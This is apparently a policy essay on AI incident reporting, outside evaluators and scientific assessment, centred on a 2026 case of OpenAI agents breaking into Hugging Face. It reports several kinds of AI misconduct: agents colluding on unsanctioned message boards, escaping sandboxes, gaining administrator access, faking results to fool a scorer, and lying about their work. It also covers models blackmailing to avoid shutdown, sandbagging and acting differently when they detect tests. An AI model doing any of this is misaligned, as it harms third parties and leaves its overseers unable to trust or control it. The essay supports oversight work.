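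The quality of the reports is a more basic problem. California requires a report to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether internal use was involved. A lawyer could meet the statement requirement by writing that models under evaluation had accessed a third party's systems and that the company had contained the incident. That statement would leave out the message board, the alert on 27 June and the 700 agents. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to.

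Officials would need to know much more to judge the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena would ask how hard the sandbox was to escape, how the company detected the break-in, whether it had seen anything similar before, and what it would change before it resumed testing. They want authorities to have the power to demand these details.

An engineer may not know the answers within three days, though. The Frontier Model Forum is right that companies will send unreliable reports if they must finish their analysis by the deadline. Arnold and Llerena propose that when a full report would get in the way of the response, companies send a simple notice first and a thorough report later. That would suit most cases. OpenAI could not have explained its agents' behaviour on 20 July, but it could have named the victim and the models involved.

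### Safe harbours and the lesson from aviation

Companies also fear that a candid report will help someone sue them. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold. Even if it does, the facts in a report could help an opponent's lawyers. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith.

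The best-known example of protection for people who report comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

Two years later, the United States had a confidential reporting system, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It works roughly as follows:

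1. A pilot who has misread a chart or strayed from an assigned altitude sends NASA a report.
2. NASA's staff remove anything that would identify the pilot, study the report and warn others of the danger.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it but will normally waive the penalty, provided that the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was inadvertent.
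4. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Without this protection, a pilot who makes a harmless mistake has good reason to keep quiet about it, and investigators can't learn from radar that a confusing chart or lack of sleep led to it. Pilots are also more willing to report because NASA cannot punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies.

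NASA's aviation reporting system would not transfer easily to AI companies. Pilots who report a mistake want protection partly because air traffic control may already have noticed it. A developer often holds the only records of an incident and may prefer to stay silent, so a promise of leniency will do little unless someone else is likely to find out. NASA can also hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but one of six large developers would be hard to disguise. And waiving a fine matters much less to a company that fears lawsuits and lost customers than waiving a suspension does to a pilot who could lose their income.

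Individual engineers are in a position more like that of pilots. An engineer who ignored an alert may know why it seemed unimportant, but will not volunteer the reason if doing so could end their career. A body like NASA, which takes confidential reports from pilots, could do the same for engineers. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but not near misses.

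A safe harbour for companies should have strict conditions. It might prevent the state from using a company's prompt and complete report as evidence when it seeks a fine, but victims could still claim compensation and investigators could still gather evidence elsewhere. A company that concealed the incident or delayed reporting it would get no protection. OpenAI waited at least 29 days before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, so it should not have qualified.

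### Australia's Rapid Review

The Medicare breach led to a cross-agency inquiry, the Rapid Review, under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them. It described the incident as unacceptable and the disclosure as inadequate.

The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. California and New York require reporting of misalignment that causes no harm only when a model deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A broader Australian duty would be the first described here that clearly covers incidents like the wiki posts. The review also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and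 considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. These two proposals are compatible if the protections exclude serious misconduct, as they do in aviation.

On the same day, the government announced that it would create a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Besides reporting incidents, companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards.

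Piper Alderman notes that the announcement does not mention "limited use" protections, which would restrict how the authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. A parliamentary committee had asked for these protections in October. They may still appear in the bill, since the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar ones. The government also has to decide which companies to cover, what counts as an incident and what "rapidly" means.

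A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay over Medicare. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of finding the intrusion on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. But the intrusion had already gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and the law would not have shortened that period because a duty to report applies only once someone has noticed an intrusion.

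### Telling governments before a model is finished

Governments could also learn about a model before anything has gone wrong. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, as appropriate. They would be open with the public about how they did so, and share more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what they should disclose and to whom. His list includes:

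- the expected start and end of training, and the computing power the company expects to use
- a description of the training data, for example how much biological sequence data it contains
- the capabilities the company expects, and whether they may approach one of its risk thresholds
- how staff will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are and how the company protects them
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

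Governments could use this information to prepare. For example, an AI safety institute could have evaluators ready when training ends, and a cyber agency could help protect the data centre from spies. Governments could also check the items against one another, because the length of a training run, its computing power, the amount of data and the model's expected capability should be roughly in proportion. They would have reason to question a company that plans to use far more computing power than before but predicts no new capabilities.

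Belfield does not think this would be much of a burden, because companies already have the information. Companies should report on security in two versions, perhaps telling the public that they consider their protection sufficient while showing the government the actual measures. He sees large public benefits in disclosing training dates, computing power and expected capabilities, but recognises that competitors could use these to work out a company's costs and release plans. He does not decide which matters more. One compromise would be to tell the government at the start and the public when the model is released. Belfield argues that disclosure to governments or the public should avoid the competition-law problems that arise when rivals exchange such information privately.

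Officials might have learned from a notice before training that OpenAI's research model existed, but they would have needed updates during the training run to learn that serious cases of forbidden communication between agents were becoming more common.

Under the nearest existing duty, large developers in California must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will require the same. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not mention these summaries, while New York's allows officials to pass on both. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict such sharing, since the federal government would take the lead on a serious threat to national security. From January, a federal agency that wants to know what a developer is running internally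 may do better to ask New York than California, where most of the developers are.

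## Having outsiders check the developer's account

An official who receives an incident report has only the developer's account of what happened. Outsiders can check that account, but their access varies widely. Some read what the developer publishes, some test its models before or after release, a few have examined its logs after an incident, and since October 2026 some have worked inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as its own staff. Outsiders with more access can check more claims, but they usually depend more on the developer's goodwill to get that access.

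### Reading documents and testing models

An outsider who has only a company's risk report can still judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI systems automating AI research, and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review's finding means that Anthropic's argument was no reason to think the risk was low, but it does not show that the risk was high.

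A reviewer cannot tell from a company's report whether the company ran its tests properly or what the report leaves out. To reduce the problem of omissions, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which let METR (2026) assess the redactions as well as the argument.

Anybody can test a released model without permission, and can therefore refute claims about how it behaves. For example, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study of an Anthropic model, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. The researcher skimmed the runs marked as cheating and at first suspected that the automated graders had made mistakes, but on a closer look found that the model had lied about which numbers its solutions used.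 An outsider with patience and some money can catch this kind of lie, but cannot learn from the finished model whether the developer had noticed it too.

Testers who get a model before its release can warn the developer while there is still time to change it. METR published the results of such tests for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before agents running on that model took part in the Hugging Face attack. METR later estimated that Sol powered only about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI's unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest, so even a perfect test of Sol would not have covered it. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risks, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

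### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Government testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's staff may lack. They also don't need a developer's money, and can run the same test on competing companies' models.

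Outside checks still need the developer's cooperation. The June 2026 US executive order on pre-release access to models keeps that access voluntary, so a developer can offer a model late or not at all without breaking the law. A scheme built around release may also do little about research prototypes.

A government test is particularly useful for showing that a problem is not limited to one company. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, and refers readers to an incident report by the UK institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Evidence from outside OpenAI makes it less likely that OpenAI's agents did this because of a quirk in the company's training or servers, and gives other developers a reason to check their own agents.

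The UK institute has also criticised the tests themselves. In a July 2025 report, it complained that many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from shutting them down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the models' other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. He has a point, since the experiment confirms that models can resort to blackmail, but it doesn't measure how often they will, which a regulator would want to know.

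### The investigation by METR and Redwood

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate misbehaving agents. The next day, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that brought METR and Redwood into the company's ongoing investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data.

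They agreed to answer seven questions. Six were close to those METR had proposed: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they cooperated. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

OpenAI gave the investigators two main sets of records. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of transcripts, eventually about 1,300, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in, which made them a poor sample for judging how many agents had stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI added transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used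 the board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

The investigators then checked how complete the new set was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although the records covered only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps. Other investigators could use the same method when a developer chooses what to hand over, as long as they have two sets of records that should match.

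The three investigators could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process). The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and left most of the reading to AI agents, using free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. These reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The reading agents also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious when it submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description.

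More awkwardly, the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR found no case in which Sol had lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed one.

### What the investigators found

The investigation found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, whereas earlier accounts had suggested that one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers".

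The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the hacking test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve as intended. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers.

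METR understands that OpenAI had never built that second check. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company to get around a check that didn't exist, when they could have cheated successfully on the first night. Others who run such tests can learn from this that locking up the answers would not have removed the agents' motive, whereas removing the impossible tasks might have.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained commands or results that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents said they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. The true number may be higher, because skilful forgeries would have been harder to find.

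### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the damage the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, response or planned repairs. They also did not look into whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else.

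The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not, for example, repeat the experiment with solvable tasks to see whether the agents behaved better. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the model. The Decoder reported that, before the investigation, METR had wanted such inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies would work, and had accepted that this could take months. In six days at OpenAI, the investigators produced an unusually detailed account of what the agents did in one week, but they did not explain how the agents came to behave that way.

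### Comparing it with OpenAI's own report

Redwood did not publish separate findings; Greenblatt's post of 27 August summarises the joint report. OpenAI wrote a separate report that covers much of what the investigators could not. In it, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to its research environment, more than two months before the break-in, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company also described further damage to its own systems. According to Axios, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and another internal model used material they had left behind to create new administrator credentials.

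Both reports identify the research model as the main attacker, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. OpenAI supplied the records for both, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' assessment informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. CrowdStrike helped validate some of the key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

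A regulator who reads both reports can treat the number of agents, their cooperation and their apparent motive as checked by outsiders. The regulator still depends mostly on OpenAI to know how the behavior arose in training and whether the repairs are adequate.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-level access at a developer. They can follow a model through training instead of arriving after something has gone wrong. METR had already tried shorter visits and other forms of inside access. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

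In another pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test from the inside how OpenAI monitors its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Even a careful reader of OpenAI's system cards could not have found that vulnerability. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the fixes.

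On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement began first. On 15 October, the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they also keep their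 work from METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much less access. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its pilots on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it.
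- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests have missed. It also plans to check whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour, although the two sides were still discussing the scope. ITPro reports that METR will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In 2027, it also plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on releases.
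- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these are useful studies by credible people, but that they fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and can speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. If one of them mentioned a strange result from a training run that wasn't on the agreed list, an evaluator with an employee's access could look it up that afternoon, while Apollo might have to negotiate for it. OpenAI could still expand the pilots into what Altman described.

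### How independent the checks are

Evaluators can have excellent access and still not be independent. Their independence depends on who grants the access, who pays, who may publish the results and who can end the arrangement.

| Check | What outsiders can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Records from a period that OpenAI chose, plus further data on request | A full report, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR could say whether it had removed anything important |
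| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports. OpenAI may withhold supporting evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

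The developer chose the evaluators and granted their access in all four cases. It could therefore pick evaluators it expects to be gentle, though METR and Apollo would be unlikely choices for a developer that wanted that. The developer's control over what evaluators may ask is probably a bigger problem. METR learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, but it could not have learned from its agreed questions whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate.

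Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has heard the story may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. Private interviews with staff,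 which METR has asked developers to allow, would help.

Funding raises different problems for outside evaluators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors, including philanthropic organisations and the UK AI Security Institute. In August, METR reported that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, an amount few other evaluators can count on.

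Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture could therefore lose much more than an evaluation fee by annoying Anthropic. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developer they assess. This rule is sensible, and Accenture's arrangement does not appear to meet it.

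Anthropic gave METR better publication terms in October than OpenAI had given it for the summer test of its monitoring. The most valuable of these may be the right to object publicly to a redaction. Developers have legitimate secrets, such as an unrepaired security flaw, and evaluators should be willing to keep them. But a public objection lets readers know that important evidence is missing, so they can avoid trusting the conclusion too much.

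The weakest point of outside review is that developers can withdraw from it. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If METR published something very damaging, Anthropic could honour its promise not to veto the report and then not renew the arrangement. METR has acknowledged that when it wrote about OpenAI, it worried about discouraging future invitations.

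Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. The trust had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If it occasionally requested an audit, even when nothing seemed wrong, outside checking would depend a little less on the managers whose work is under review.

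### Making audits compulsory

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes audits mandatory. A developer under such a law cannot end outside checks because it disliked the last report. But requiring an audit does not by itself settle who chooses the auditor, who pays, or whether the public sees the results. Some critics of private AI auditors compare them with accounting firms, which have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. A legislature could reduce that incentive by having a public body assign the auditors and collect the fees from developers.

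Two California bills address the supply of auditors. AB 1405 would create a state registry of AI auditors, where officials could record who does this work and any complaints about them, although being registered would not prove that an auditor is competent. SB 813 would instead give private bodies a role in certifying developers' safety practices.

The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. Suppose an auditor had visited OpenAI at the end of June 2026 to check whether staff followed the company's procedures. The auditor might have found that the monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the on-call staff responded and recorded their decision to let the test continue, all of which could have passed the audit. To find the danger, the auditor would have had to look at what the agents were doing and judge whether the decision was good. That takes the technical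 expertise and access that embedded evaluators have, so a mandatory audit limited to paperwork could be less informative than a voluntary one with that expertise and access.

### Models that recognise tests

Even fully independent evaluators would face the technical problem that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. OpenAI warned on 3 December 2026 that this ability grows with each generation. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to its successor. Models notice inconsistent replies from software tools, artificial data and obstacles that look planted, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

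Anthropic raises the same concern in its 2026 risk report, saying that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

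*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models respond to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real work, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. This is the best recent evidence from OpenAI on the worry that models behave well only when they think someone is watching, and it points the other way.

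The models did recognise the test more often. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being evaluated in 57–84% of test cases, against 5–24% of real ones. But their guess about the test's purpose made a bigger difference. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, and only 23% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attacker's trick.

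Guesses and success could be correlated without one causing the other, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling models only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the evaluation's correct aim raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong aim lowered it. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

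The test by peralice gave a different result for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the researcher added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The researcher tried this on one kind of task over a couple of days, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But if both results hold, recognising tests makes some models look worse than they are and others look better, so an evaluator cannot fix the problem by applying the same correction to every score.

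When models recognise tests, their test results need to be compared with records of real use, which developers hold and outside testers usually don't. Government testers who receive only a finished model can't make this comparison either. Access to a company's logs therefore becomes more valuable, and testing released models becomes less so. In December, the UK AI Security Institute warned policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly to keep up with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

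Developers are trying to make their tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure around them. OpenAI's auditing agents, which search for failures that its fixed tests miss, have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. OpenAI cautions that these searches depend on the agents' access and resources and do not show how often the failures occur in real use.

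A model can reveal a great deal even when it knows it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew somebody was scoring them and planned much of what they did around the scorer. An evaluator who threw out those transcripts because the agents had recognised the test would have lost the evidence of a real break-in.

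## Combining findings into a shared scientific assessment

By late 2026, several organisations had published evidence on how often AI agents break out of test environments. OpenAI had published its incident reports, METR and Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face attack, the UK AI Security Institute had reported unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests, and Irregular had explained its mistakes. But these accounts cover different periods and count different things, so nobody can simply add them up. A scientific assessment is an attempt to combine such findings into one account that most experts would accept, and that a minister who has read none of the originals can use.

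### From scattered reports to an agreed account

Assessors need common categories before they can compare companies' findings. OpenAI at first handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki posts as a research matter. Google did not regard Gemini's break-ins as misalignment. An assessment that included only the cases companies labelled as misalignment would miss several break-ins.

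The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common framework for AI incident reports in February 2025. Its 29 criteria include the date of the incident, the type and severity of the harm, and the kind of AI system and task involved. The OECD also separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly cause harm and would include most near misses. If companies and governments all filled in the same fields, assessors could quickly see which kinds of system caused the most trouble. But the framework is voluntary, and it has to suit hiring software and self-driving cars as well as frontier models. A company might complete a form about the Hugging Face attack without explaining how the agents got out of the sandbox.

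The authors must also grade the evidence. An outsider's test is usually better evidence than a company's description of its own test, and results from several teams that shared no data are better still. The number of documents is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because documents can share a source. For example, OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation both depend on OpenAI's records.

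The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind, rates how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree, then combines the two into a level of confidence. When it can estimate a probability, it uses words with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. By the IPCC's method, there is strong evidence that models sometimes break into real systems during tests, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all admitted it, but very weak evidence on how often they do so.

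Reviewers then look for errors and omissions, and some will disagree with the draft. It is usually more helpful to set out both views and explain what evidence would settle the matter than to search for a sentence everyone can accept. Such a sentence may contain almost no information.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. It came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UK Government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026.

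Bengio leads a team of more than 30 writers who jointly have full discretion over the text. They come mainly from universities, think tanks and non-profit groups, and none lists a frontier developer as an affiliation. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated members of a separate advisory panel, which gives technical feedback but does not endorse any policy. The countries include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. American researchers still took part as writers and senior advisers, but a US official who dislikes a conclusion can say that the US government had no representative on the panel.

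Companies take part as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among 18 industry organisations that commented on the draft, alongside about 30 from civil society. The writers consider comments and adopt them "where appropriate", so a company can object to a sentence but not veto it. Publishing the comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, would let readers see what the companies asked for.

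The companies influence the Report more through what they publish. Bengio and colleagues synthesise existing research, and for many facts about the newest models their only source is the developer's system card. If a developer leaves a result out of its card, the writers cannot include it in the Report. They describe this dependence in a chapter on what developers know and others do not.

### How the Report marks uncertainty

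The Report marks references to company publications with an asterisk, so readers can tell which evidence comes from companies. For example, the claim that AI gave people substantial help in one weapons study comes from Anthropic alone, while the result of a well-known virology test comes from outside researchers.

Most sections also have a passage on gaps in the evidence, which researchers can use to decide what to work on next. The passage on cyberattacks explains that a test can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers in training, and understate it if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

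For the most part, though, the report expresses uncertainty in ordinary words such as "substantial uncertainty" and "some experts", which lack the fixed meanings the IPCC gives its terms. Its chapter on loss of control reports that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others find them likely enough to deserve attention. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about future models' abilities and behaviour, and about how people will use them. Explaining the disagreement is more helpful than a bland compromise, but a minister still cannot tell whether the sceptics are half the field or a small minority. The 2026 edition partly makes up for this with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD.

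### One finding on its way from a system card to the Report

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

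Nine months later, the finding appears in the Report's chapter on biological and chemical risks and, more briefly, in its executive summary:

| Detail in the system card | Chapter | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution | Kept | Kept, but as something "multiple developers" did |
| Tests had neither proved the danger nor ruled it out | Kept | Only the second half kept |
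| The model helped people more than the internet alone | Kept, as "substantial assistance" | Lost |
| The help raised scores about two and a half times | Lost | Lost |
| Participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work | Softened to "proxy tasks" | Lost |

The loss of the number matters most, because "substantial" could mean an improvement of a third or a tenfold one, and a regulator would treat them very differently. Bengio and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for their small samples but do not give Anthropic's sample size. They call the trial a "real-world" study, which makes the finding seem stronger in the Report than in the original because readers can easily imagine people working in a laboratory.

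The executive summary combines three decisions that the chapter describes separately, so its readers would assume that all three companies had applied the same standard. OpenAI took precautions with two models because it lacked definitive evidence either way. Anthropic could not rule out that further testing would show its model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind acted after a model set off an early warning in its safety framework.

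The writers also added context that no system card contained and that officials needed to judge how much weight to give Anthropic's result. They presented it alongside the virology test, in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. They reported some experts' view that novices still face significant challenges in getting equipment and restricted materials and in carrying out complex procedures, and explained that weapons treaties and secrecy make direct experiments difficult. They concluded that larger studies would have to confirm the results so far.

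### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit and a more political origin. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve for three years, independently of any government or company. They first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. A fuller report should follow in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

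The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the UN panel's co-chair Maria Ressa explains that the panel included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus on it. This makes the report hard to dismiss, but it also keeps out the newest findings. When the panel published its report, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had been seeing agents with forbidden internet access for about five weeks, but scientists could not have reached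 a consensus on evidence that only OpenAI had.

The warnings that made it into the report are correct but general. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* lists several. One is that science cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and evidence is growing that they sometimes do not. Another is that there are no reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. Neither is specific enough for an engineer to act on. But the report went to all 193 UN member states, and the panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government without that expertise could reasonably use these warnings to justify hiring its first evaluators.

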